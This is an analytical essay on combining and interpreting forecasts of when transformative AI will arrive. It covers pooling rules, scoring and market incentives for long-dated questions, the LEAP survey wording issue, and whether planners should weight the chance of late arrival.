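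Some rules adjust the spread of a pooled forecast, but they have to be fitted to past outcomes. In simulations by Cunen and colleagues, linear pooling and hazard blending gave distributions that were too wide even when both sources were unbiased. Two rules that were more flexible corrected this when fitted to 1,000 past years, but with only 20 they overcorrected and gave distributions that were too narrow. When one source was much better than the other, every combination based on 20 years did worse than the better source alone. Forecasters of transformative AI have no past arrivals to fit a rule to, so any correction to the width of their pooled forecast would be a guess.

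Extremizing, a cruder correction, raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the geometric mean of odds in the illustration falls from 24% to 15% for 2050 and from 8% to about 2% for 2100. Extremizing doesn't always thin the tail, because it pushes every probability away from 50%. The same power would raise LEAP's figure of about 60% for AGI after 2050 or never to 65%.

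The usual justification for extremizing is that forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence, and averaging their forecasts gives each piece less than its full effect. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence and both end at 25%. Someone who combined their evidence would say 10%. If they had both started at 10% and ended at 25%, the combined figure would be 50%. Extremizing should therefore push the average away from the starting point, but AI forecasters don't agree on one. They also share most of their evidence, such as benchmark results and METR's task lengths, so extremizing would count it several times.

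### Whether short-run results carry over

The best evidence for averaging odds comes from questions that have already resolved. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää and colleagues tested several rules for combining forecasts, using predictions by 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the average probability or the median, and extremizing it improved accuracy further.

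Results from Metaculus are similar but less dramatic. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. On roughly 850 resolved yes-or-no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the average probability 0.122. Without that weighting, the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight therefore made more difference than the choice of combining method. Extremizing slightly improved the Brier score but worsened a logarithmic score.

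These results probably apply only weakly to forecasts of arrival after 2100. On a question that closes next month, a forecast of 0.1% is often based on a particular fact, and people who give such forecasts carelessly soon get a bad track record. Nobody has a track record on forecasts for 2100, and a figure of 0.1% for that date is more likely to come from the curve a forecaster chose than from something she knows.

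A funder also needs an estimate of expected value rather than a good score. A programme's expected value is proportional to the probability that it pays off, which is why *Average probabilities, not log odds* treats probabilities as the right scale for decisions. The three forecasters' lognormal curves give a 3%, 15% and 61% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2060. If the foundation thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right, its programme has a 27% chance of starting before transformative AI. The geometric mean of odds would put this at 17% and the median at 15%, and either figure would undervalue the programme by more than a third.

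Ord reaches a similar position because experts still disagree. In his essay for Forethought, he suggests that people could do a lot worse than mix the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which would be a linear pool. He argues that someone with a narrow forecast must think that well-informed people who disagree with her are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does. This is a good argument for pooling several views, but it doesn't settle which ones to include or how to weight them.

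The choice of forecasters can matter more than the rule for combining them. If we ignore the differences between their thresholds, a linear pool of Kokotajlo, Alexander and Ord puts about 21% of the probability after 2050 and 7% after 2100, while the geometric mean of odds puts 19% and 5% there. Adding the LEAP experts as a fourth forecaster raises the linear pool's figures to 31% and 10%.

### Which rule the published forecasts use

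Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts used linear pooling, meaning they averaged the respondents' fitted curves. The tail of their forecast therefore reflects disagreement between respondents as well as each respondent's own uncertainty. The pooled hazard can fall over time even if it rises in every individual curve. On their graph, the 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence band than the 2022 one because a larger sample made the average more precise, not because respondents agreed more.

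The headline figures from LEAP are medians. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, use averages only for questions about overall scenarios, where the probabilities have to total 100%. For other questions they also publish pooled distributions, which include the disagreement between experts. Across the questions in the first three waves that let experts express uncertainty, this disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variation, and the experts' own uncertainty for the other 49%.

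LEAP's quartile dates for AGI (2039, 2050 and 2065) are medians too, so they leave out most of this disagreement. If the split for AGI dates resembles the split for the earlier questions, a linear pool of the same answers would be wider and probably have an upper quartile later than 2065.

Metaculus bases its community prediction on the median, with more weight on recent forecasts. When it splits an event into several questions, the medians may not add up to 100%. Its date questions can have an open upper end, which groups "never" with every date beyond the question's range. Metaculus has also published a second forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and extremizes the result. The two forecasts could therefore have different tails even when they use the same people's answers.

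Epoch AI's 2023 *Literature review of TAI timelines* combined forecasts from models by linear pooling and forecasts from people by the geometric mean of odds. Epoch AI's staff weighted the sources using their judgement of each one, and the weights did not necessarily match their overall views on timelines. The probabilities of late arrival below are 100% minus the review's cumulative probabilities.

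| Epoch AI's pools | Rule | After 2050 or never | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Weighted linear pooling | 73% | 46% |
| Judgement-based forecasts | Weighted geometric mean of odds | 43% | 12% |

Most of the difference comes from the forecasts themselves, because the models had longer tails. Applying linear pooling to the judgement-based group, with the same weights, leaves its figure for 2050 at 43% and raises its figure for 2100 only to 15%. One model, "Phase transitions and AGI", put 79% of its probability after 2100 and had a weight of 16%, so it contributed about 13 of the 46 percentage points.

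While updating the review, Atkinson also used a different rule, the geometric mean of odds, to combine gamma curves for the individual forecasts from Samotsvety, a forecasting group. The result put 41% of the probability after 2050 and 11% after 2100, close to the group's own aggregate. A foundation can use almost any rule that works on probabilities when forecasters broadly agree, but the choice matters when a few of them put most of their probability after 2100 and the rest put almost none there.

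## Why forecasts that resolve decades ahead are poorly rewarded

A foundation that pools forecasts assumes that the forecasters thought carefully and reported what they believe. Platforms and tournaments encourage both on short-run questions by scoring forecasts against what happens, but the score for a question about 2050 or 2100 may come too late to affect how people forecast.

### How a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

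Suppose a forecaster privately gives a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2050 or never. The simplest scoring rule would give her the probability she assigned to whatever happened. If she honestly reported 30%, she would expect a score of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.58. If she reported 0%, she would expect 0.70, so the rule would reward her for leaving the tail out of her forecast. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the same problem with the roll of a die.

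Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a forecaster expects her best score when she reports her true probability. Lower Brier scores are better. If she believes an event has a 30% chance, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.25 for reporting 10% and 0.30 for reporting 0%. Misreporting adds the square of the difference between her report and her belief to her expected Brier score.

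Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which heavily penalizes neglecting an unlikely outcome that then happens. A forecaster who lowers the probability that AI won't arrive by 2050 from 1% to 0.1% gains 0.009 if it arrives by then and loses 2.3 if it doesn't.

A proper score can still lead to dishonest forecasts if prizes don't rise in proportion to it. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. Metaculus splits tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total score, which it considers close to proper when a tournament has many independent questions. Timeline questions are far from independent, because one burst of AI progress would affect them all. Someone who wanted to win could gamble on very early or very late dates, so it isn't obvious which way this would bias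 forecasts.

### What changes when the score comes in 2050

Suppose a sponsor offers to pay the forecaster $1,000 in 2050, minus $1,000 times her Brier score. Reporting 10% when she believes 30% would cost her $40 on average. If she discounts future money at 5% a year, that $40 is worth about $12 today. She could easily gain more than that by telling an audience or an employer what they want to hear. She may also retire or die before the forecast resolves.

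If the sponsor paid everyone in 2050 regardless of the outcome, she would still earn the most by reporting honestly, though only by $12. But if transformative AI arrives before 2050, the answer is known as soon as it arrives, whereas nobody can confirm that it hasn't arrived by 2050 until that year. If the sponsor pays as soon as the answer is known, a forecaster who discounts the future does better by understating the tail.

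Let p be her true probability of late arrival, D the present value of a dollar paid in 2050, and E the present value of a dollar paid when AI arrives earlier. Under either the Brier score or the logarithmic score, her best report is

q = pD/[pD + (1 − p)E]

For example, suppose she gives late arrival a 50% chance and expects AI in 2035 if it comes before 2050. At 5% interest, D is 0.31 and E is 0.64, so her best report is about 32%. If she doesn't care about anything after 2040, D is zero and her best report is 0%, because the only score she cares about is one she would receive if AI had already arrived.

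Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question. If it stopped averaging when the question resolved, a first-year forecast in the same example would count for one-ninth of the total if AI arrived in 2035, but only one twenty-fourth if AI had not arrived by 2050. The best first-year report would then be 27% instead of 50%. Metaculus avoids this problem by averaging over the whole scheduled period and entering zeros for the time after an early resolution. Every year then has the same weight regardless of when the question resolves, but a forecaster may still care less about a score she receives in 2050 than about one she receives in 2035.

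Forecasters who correctly predict early dates also gain reputations sooner. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the people who predicted it will get credit at once. Someone who put a 40% chance on it arriving after 2050 can't be fully vindicated for another 24 years, though she gets some credit sooner because each year without it counts against those who expected it earlier.

Early results can also favor a forecaster who gives less probability to distant dates. The unsure forecaster from the earlier illustration gives more probability than the confident one to dates after 2050, but also to the next few years. If AI hasn't arrived by 2031, the confident forecaster will therefore score better. The unsure forecaster's wider spread starts to help her only if AI hasn't arrived after 2035, the median they share.

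### What a market price would mean

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. One such contract might pay $1 in 2050 if transformative AI has not arrived by then. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in 24 years is worth 31 cents now. If the true probability is 50%, the contract is worth about 16 cents today, and someone who reads that price as a probability would put the chance of late arrival at about 16%.

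The price might not settle at 16 cents, though. Many exchanges create contracts in pairs, one for each outcome, so the two prices must add up to a dollar. Suppose that traders all give late arrival a 50% chance, expect AI in 2035 if it comes before 2050, and can earn 5% a year elsewhere. The "arrived" contract is then worth 32 cents to them, so the pair is worth only 48 cents. They would buy the "not by 2050" contract only at 16 cents or less, and bet against it only above 68 cents. Any price in between could persist because traders would earn more by investing elsewhere than by correcting it.

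Some exchanges pay interest on money tied up in open positions. This table shows how much that would help in the same illustration.

| Interest the exchange pays | Value today of "not by 2050" | Value today of "arrived by 2050" | Prices of "not by 2050" that nobody would correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 cents | 32 cents | 16 to 68 cents |
| 3% | 32 cents | 42 cents | 32 to 58 cents |
| 5% | 50 cents | 50 cents | None: the price would be 50 cents |

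Interest on traders' stakes makes up for the delay if it matches what they could earn elsewhere and they trust the exchange to survive until 2050. But traders may still value money differently after AI arrives. If AI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar will matter less, and if it causes a catastrophe, the dollar may be worthless. If AI destroys wages and savings earn huge returns, a dollar could matter much more.

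Suppose a dollar is worth m times as much in a world where AI has arrived, and p is the probability that it won't arrive by 2050. Even with full interest, the price of the "not by 2050" contract would be p/[p + (1 − p)m]. If p is 50%, the price is 67 cents when m is one-half and 33 cents when m is 2. Nobody knows m, so a reader can't correct the price for it.

### What happens beyond the last date on the scale

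On Metaculus date questions with an open upper end, forecasters draw a probability curve over a range of dates, and Metaculus scores the curve's height at the date the event happens. If the event happens after the range ends, or never happens, Metaculus scores only the total probability the forecaster placed beyond the end, as it would score a yes-or-no forecast.

Suppose a Metaculus question's range ends in 2100 and two forecasters each put 20% beyond it, one thinking of the years just after 2100 and the other of "never". Metaculus collects the same number from both and would give them the same score. The scoring rule rewards them for getting the 20% right, so it doesn't bias the total, but it gives them no reason to think about which outcomes the 20% covers.

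LEAP collects even less detail on questions that ask for a range. Panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. At the 75th percentile, the scoring rule penalizes underestimation three times as heavily as overestimation by the same amount, so the best answer is the true 75th percentile. None of these answers describes how the quarter of the probability above that point is distributed. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to estimate it and warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails.

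### Paying forecasters before the answer is known

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-run questions, is the most thoroughly tested way to reward forecasters without waiting for questions to resolve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two independent groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The organiser can pay the prizes as soon as both groups have answered.

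If forecasters win by all giving the same number, they can coordinate on a lazy answer. For example, three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. If everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the work, and expects careful people to reach the same answer, the others have to do the work to win.

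In a randomised experiment, people under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Karger and colleagues report that the resulting policy recommendations looked sound in hindsight.

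The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. It had to use questions whose answers researchers could check, so it can't show that forecasters who try hard know much about 2050. The method also rewards a forecaster for repeating an error she expects others to make. Karger and colleagues think recruiting people with strong records makes this unlikely. But the tournament's superforecasters badly underestimated AI's chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who recognized their error would have scored better by giving a similarly low estimate.

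The method can also erase disagreement that a funder needs to know about. In the pooling example, the three forecasters' average for late arrival was 32% and their median was 20%. If each had instead correctly predicted the median, the average would also have been 20%. The superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question moved closer together during the tournament. They may have learned about the question from each other, or learned to predict each other's answers.

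Self-resolving markets also pay people without waiting for the event. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters report one after another, with some chance that the market closes after each report. Most participants are then paid according to how well they predicted the final forecast. That forecast stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the earlier reports and also has her own information.

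*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, doubts that markets settled on their own prices work. It describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of outcomes correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the market on its final prices. The result is not evidence that self-resolution works, because the traders had expected an ordinary market. If they had known how it would settle, they could have traded on guesses about the final price without considering the studies. The design by Srinivasan and colleagues is more careful, but for transformative AI, the last person to report in 2026 would know what the others think and still have no better view of 2050 than the others had together.

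Forecasts of short-run indicators can be checked against real outcomes. For example, one LEAP question concerns METR's measure of the longest task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. That length roughly doubled from 1.5 hours while the survey was still open.

The indicator is hard to connect to the tail. Suppose a forecaster gives late arrival a 30% chance if AI passes some test by 2028 and a 50% chance if it doesn't, and thinks the two outcomes equally likely, so her overall forecast is 40%. By the end of 2028 she will know whether AI passed, but not whether the 30% or the 50% was accurate. The tournament found no significant link between short-run accuracy and views on risks by 2100, so predicting the test result well would be little evidence for either number.

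Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They suggest also scoring people on how well they predict others' judgments of which questions are informative. They think that even if their overall approach improves forecasts only one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be massive.

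### Letting a later panel decide

For questions that no reliable data will settle, LEAP plans to ask its panelists on the resolution date what they think the true answer is. This lets LEAP score vague questions, but it doesn't shorten the wait. LEAP's AGI question can't resolve as "no" until 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute has announced survey waves only through 2028.

It can also confuse readers about what the forecasters predicted. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that panelists had instead predicted what percentage of LEAP members would choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" at the end of 2030.

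The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that the report had run together:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The probability that progress will be rapid can be quite different from the probability that a panel will choose "rapid". In one of titotal's examples, a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, so her forecast of the panel choosing "rapid" should be 36%.

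The best answer to the third question also depends on how the institute scores errors. Suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Her best answer is 36% because the institute squares the errors, but it would be 20% if the institute used their absolute size. Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, and one superforecaster who took part admitted to misreading the question.

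By early December the institute had corrected its paper and its public summary. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute defended asking about the panel, arguing that nobody could objectively score a question about which scenario came true. It also argued that the mistake didn't affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood. He suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question that can be scored. This seems right, since a planner needs the forecaster's own belief even if nobody can reward it.

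The correction didn't address the critics' second complaint. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected AI to stall would have had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. We therefore can't infer how likely a stall is from the experts' forecast that 28% of panelists would choose "slow".

LEAP's later AGI question asks for the probability of a majority verdict by a panel, not of AGI itself. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 85% chance this century, but thinks the panel would deny a real AGI 10% of the time and accept a false one 20% of the time. Her answer should be about 80%, so her 15% tail would appear as 20%. Expected mistakes by the panel tend to pull answers towards the middle, which makes a small tail look larger.

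### How accurate forecasts are over long periods

There is very little evidence on whether anyone forecasts well over decades. In a 2019 review, Muehlhauser looked for it in past forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Most were vague and gave no probabilities, and he could seldom compare them with a simple baseline to tell whether they had been difficult. The forecasters also usually had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate, so even a poor record wouldn't show how well people could forecast if accuracy were well rewarded.

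*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) checked probabilities that forecasters had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage. So expertise can help over long periods, at least on some subjects. But borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, so a forecaster who expects little change will usually be right about them and could be badly wrong about AI.

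Forecasting platforms are too young to provide much evidence about long-range forecasts. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on the site with forecasts made five years before resolution.

Even with more data, raw scores would be hard to compare across time spans. As a comment on *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* explains, a calibrated forecaster who says 80% expects a Brier score of 0.16, while one who says 50% expects 0.25. Scores can therefore get worse over longer periods just because forecasters are correctly less certain.

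### Whether the incentives bias the tail

For dates around 2050, a forecaster who discounts the future and collects her reward when the question resolves has an incentive to understate the probability that AI arrives late. In the earlier example, she reports 32% instead of 50%. A foundation that took the 32% at face value would undervalue by about a third a programme that is useful only if AI arrives late.

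Few published forecasts are likely to contain a bias that large, because the reward is so small. With $1,000 at stake, reporting 32% would gain her about $15 in today's money. LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey whatever they answer, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations, the latter awarded before the outcome is known. A panelist therefore has little financial reason to calculate the most profitable distortion or to spend an afternoon thinking about 2070.

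Other incentives could lead forecasters to give late dates more probability. People who predict AI within two years could soon be publicly wrong, so cautious forecasters may choose later dates. Traders who expect money to matter less after AI arrives would bid up contracts that pay out if AI has not arrived by 2050. Nobody has measured any of these effects on timeline forecasts, so a foundation has no sound basis for raising or lowering a published probability for 2050 to correct for them.

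For dates after 2100, the incentives mostly add noise to forecasts. Nobody forecasting today expects to be rewarded for distinguishing 2150 from "never", and most surveys and platforms don't include the distinction. A forecaster can put 2% or 20% on those dates, and no result in her lifetime will show which was the better answer.

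## Why late arrival gets little weight in practice

A forecaster can publish a forecast with a long tail and still ignore the tail when making plans. She may give transformative AI a one-in-three chance of arriving after 2050 and still reject every project that takes ten years. In his essay for Forethought, Ord suggests how this happens. When people ask when AI will arrive, a forecaster with a very wide distribution answers with a single figure, such as "four years". Almost everyone hears that as "between three and five years" and plans accordingly.

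Ord illustrates the danger by dividing Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms. The forecast implies a 28% chance that AI arrives during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. A government that prepared only for the next term would be planning for the most likely case but would still have a 65% chance of being wrong. It would be unprepared if AI arrived in 2027, and it would see no reason to start projects that mature in the 2040s.

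Ord says the world at large does too little to hedge against early arrival, while people who work on making AI go well "might be" doing too little to take advantage of late arrival. He is cautious about the second claim because it is hard to know everything the field is working on. He thinks people in the field probably underrate work that takes five or more years to produce results. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years, it will still be their best option about half the time after considering them.

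Ord's own forecast makes this plausible. Under a lognormal curve through his 10% point of three years and his median of 2038, a ten-year project has a 57% chance of finishing before transformative AI. On timing alone, the person doing it should switch only to a quicker project worth more than 57% as much, and Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He also accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which he thinks is sometimes a stronger reason to hurry than the risk of finishing too late.

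### Do people really plan around one date?

Ord gives no data on how people interpret a forecast that names a single year. The closest test is *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts*, a national survey of Americans. Most respondents who saw a single predicted temperature expected the actual temperature to fall within a range around it. This supports Ord's view that people hear a number as a range. But people can learn how wide that range should be for temperatures because they check forecasts against the weather every day, and they have had no such practice with AI forecasts.

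There is better evidence that people ignore the less likely possibility when they use a forecast. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports eight studies in which participants compared two explanations. The participants accepted that the less plausible one might be true, but ignored it when they made predictions.

Johnson and Hill found the same habit in predictions about share prices (*Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, 2017). They told online participants that a foreign government had a 70% chance of raising public spending and a 30% chance of cutting it. When neither policy was likely to lift American shares, participants predicted an average rise of 0.33% over three months. When a spending cut was likely to lift them, they predicted 0.37%. Taking the 30% chance into account would have raised that prediction to about 1.75%. Investing experience made no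 difference.

A planner who ignores a 30% chance of late arrival makes much the same mistake. But the participants were members of the public answering questions about imaginary events, and a foundation's staff may think harder about a real grant. The habit is also to ignore whichever outcome seems less likely, so someone who accepts LEAP's figure of about 60% for AGI after 2050 or never would ignore early arrival instead, which is the mistake Ord sees in the wider world.

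Johnson and Hill cite an earlier finding that people are more likely to consider several possibilities when some are threatening. People may therefore find it easier to forget a 20% chance that transformative AI takes until 2070 than a 20% chance that it arrives within five years, since only the early arrival is alarming.

Asking planners to write out a full distribution may not help. Hu and Simmons (2023) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, writing down a distribution usually made people more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. The predictions were short-run, but the results are a reason to doubt that planners will take the tail into account just because they have written it down.

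### Scenarios, colleagues and deadlines

Vivid stories about the near future may also draw attention away from late dates. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues. According to Ord, they meant 2027 as an illustration of early arrival, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

There is some evidence that a scenario can change experts' views of slow investments. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran workshops for American transport agencies, described in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). Executives, planners and other experts judged proposed highways, ports and rail lines over a 30-year horizon. Each expert then read one scenario, watched a video about it and discussed it with a group. Afterwards, experts tended to favour an investment more if it was useful in their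 scenario and less if it wasn't.

The workshops had no control group, but the organisers assigned scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so differences between the experts are unlikely to explain the pattern. By analogy, a funder who has just read about AI taking over research in 2027 will probably place less value on a programme that matures in 2060. The experts answered on the day of the workshop, so the effect may not last.

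The experts later saw all the scenarios together. By the end of the day, more than half of their judgments had changed, but their overall confidence was about the same. Phadnis and colleagues also found that experts preferred more flexible investments after using several scenarios. A funder could therefore try reading a detailed story about AI arriving in 2060 alongside one about 2027.

Social selection, another possible cause, mainly explains why a group's forecasts are early. People who join AI safety because they expect AI soon then meet colleagues who expect the same. Selection doesn't explain why a member who gives late arrival a 20% chance would act as though the chance were zero, unless she plans by her colleagues' beliefs instead of her own.

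Some people outside AI circles also have short timelines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. By contrast, *When Will AI Transform Society? (2025)* finds that the Swedish public considers transformative AI unlikely, and warns that this could lead to too little investment in long-term safety. In the same survey, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to give slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence. Ord's claim about the wider world could be true of both groups, because it concerns what people do to prepare, and an official who expects AGI in 2029 may still have no plan for it.

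Career and funding cycles also discourage slow work. A grantmaker who has to show results within three years will avoid a twenty-year project even if she never thinks about AI, so a shortage of slow projects is poor evidence that people are neglecting late arrival. A better test would be whether slow work lost more support among funders whose AI timelines shortened than among other funders, but there seem to be no published figures on this.

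It is also unclear whether urgency improves or harms a person's reputation. Warnings about next year attract attention, but Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole AI safety community if 2027 passes quietly. Someone may also have an honest reason to talk mostly about AI arriving in three years, even if she thinks ten or twenty is more likely, because early arrival would matter so much. Her listeners can easily mistake this emphasis for a forecast.

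### The case for giving late arrival little weight

A planner who considers the whole distribution may still have good reason to concentrate on early dates. A project's expected value depends on how likely each arrival date is and on the project's leverage at that date, meaning how much the same effort would change the outcome. If effort aimed at early arrival has much more leverage, a planner can rationally give late arrival less weight than its probability alone would suggest.

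Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists several reasons why AI safety work might have more leverage if AI comes soon. Fewer people will have had time to join the field, so each contributes more. It is also easier to predict which companies, governments and methods will matter. And someone who prepares for early arrival can change plans if AI is delayed, but the years lost by preparing for 2050 can't be recovered if AI arrives in 2028.

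In a post for the newsletter *Multiplier*, Levin quantifies the argument. He starts with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, multiplies each period's share by a guess about leverage, and rescales the results to total 100%.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjusting for leverage |
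|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin applies this to a hypothetical student who could start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If she assumes that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equals five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

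With the decision shares, starting work at once scores 60 (15 + 25 + 20) and the degree scores 63 (1.4 × 45). After the adjustment for leverage, starting at once scores 87 and the degree about 60.

Levin says the multipliers may well be "totally wrong". He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey at Coefficient Giving in 2024. A multiplier below three could still favour starting work. If leverage were the same in every later period, anything above 1.2 before 2029 would be enough. But the example can't show how to treat a project that pays off in 2060, because the degree has no effect after 2036.

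### Why leverage can grow with time

Some slow work achieves much less if it starts late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, points out that money, skills and communities can grow over time. It puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a movement that starts five years late will be 38% to 67% smaller at every later date than if it had started now. Delay therefore does more damage to a movement that needs twenty years to grow than to a report about the politics of the 2040s, which a planner can postpone with little loss.

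Early arrival also has less leverage if success is worth less there. MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They separate two ways of helping:

- Reducing the risk that AI takes over. The benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover.
- Improving the future if AI doesn't take over. The benefit is the improvement multiplied by the probability of avoiding a takeover.

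MacAskill and Taylor estimate that a future without a takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore have to cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to have more impact there. They think experienced researchers who can start today may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because new projects need time before they can use large sums.

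They estimate that a future without a takeover is worth 55% to 90% more in the 2035 world than in the 2045 world, largely because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. They still tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future, rather than prevent a takeover, focus on the 2045 world, where they think humanity is more likely to keep control.

These numbers are fragile. MacAskill and Taylor say they might have reached a different ranking on another day or with a slightly different model. The latest arrival date they consider is 2045, so their note is of little use for judging AI that arrives after 2050. It does show that leverage depends on a person's goal and on whether she is offering labour or money.

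Delaney lists further reasons to plan for longer timelines. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years, and some international agreements need many steps in sequence. He still finds the reasons for focusing on shorter timelines a little stronger, and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's distribution, which is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast and about 2033 on Ord's. Taken literally, this rule would give late arrival no weight. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across every possible date. He also thinks people should specialise even if they all agree on the forecast, with staff at AI companies preparing for very short timelines and school pupils for longer ones.

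### Health and climate are different

These arguments about leverage apply only to efforts to influence AI. A vaccine programme doesn't become more effective because few people are working on AI safety, and knowing which company will build transformative AI doesn't help an engineer design a sea wall. A funder who rejects slow work on health or climate therefore needs a reason other than leverage.

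One possible reason is that a funder could move the money to AI safety. Funding anything else would then mean giving up the high leverage of AI work now. But that is as true of quick health projects as of slow ones, and it matters only if she is free to change fields. A foundation that must spend its money on health has to compare health projects with each other.

For such a foundation, the programme that begins to produce benefits in 2060 may do most of its good if AI arrives late. In that case, early arrival gives it less leverage. Waiting could also do harm for reasons unrelated to AI. If a programme needs thirty years of research, starting in 2031 instead of 2026 means five more years of the disease.

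Ord's complaint that people underrate slow projects doesn't automatically apply to health or climate funders either, because he was discussing work to make the AI transition go well.

### How to tell neglect from justified discounting

A planner with good reason to give late arrival little weight should be able to state her probability of late arrival, p, and a leverage ratio, k. The leverage ratio is what the slow project would achieve if AI arrived late, divided by what the quick project would achieve if AI arrived early.

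Suppose that the quick project helps only if transformative AI arrives by 2050, the slow project helps only if it arrives later or never, and both cost the same. The slow project has the higher expected value if

p × k > 1 − p

The next table gives the smallest ratio that would favour the slow project under each of several forecasts discussed earlier. The forecasts define advanced AI differently, and the table does not adjust for this.

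| Forecast | Probability after 2050 or never | The slow project wins if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, adjusted for the November revision | 4% to 7% | 13 to 24 |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | 10% | 9 |
| Ord | 33% | 2 |
| LEAP experts | 60% | 0.7 |

A planner who accepts Kokotajlo's 10% and thinks her slow project has a ratio of 3 can reasonably reject it, because she has counted late arrival and found that it matters too little. If she accepts Ord's 33% and the same ratio, she should choose the slow project. If she rejects it anyway because "AI will be here by 2038", she is planning around the median.

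Growth can produce a ratio of 9. A movement that grew 10% a year would be almost ten times its original size after 24 years, in 2050. If its impact grew in proportion and it started out as effective as the quick project, it would just pass the threshold for Kokotajlo's earlier forecast. But few movements grow steadily for that long, and their impact may grow more slowly than their membership as other people take up the same problem.

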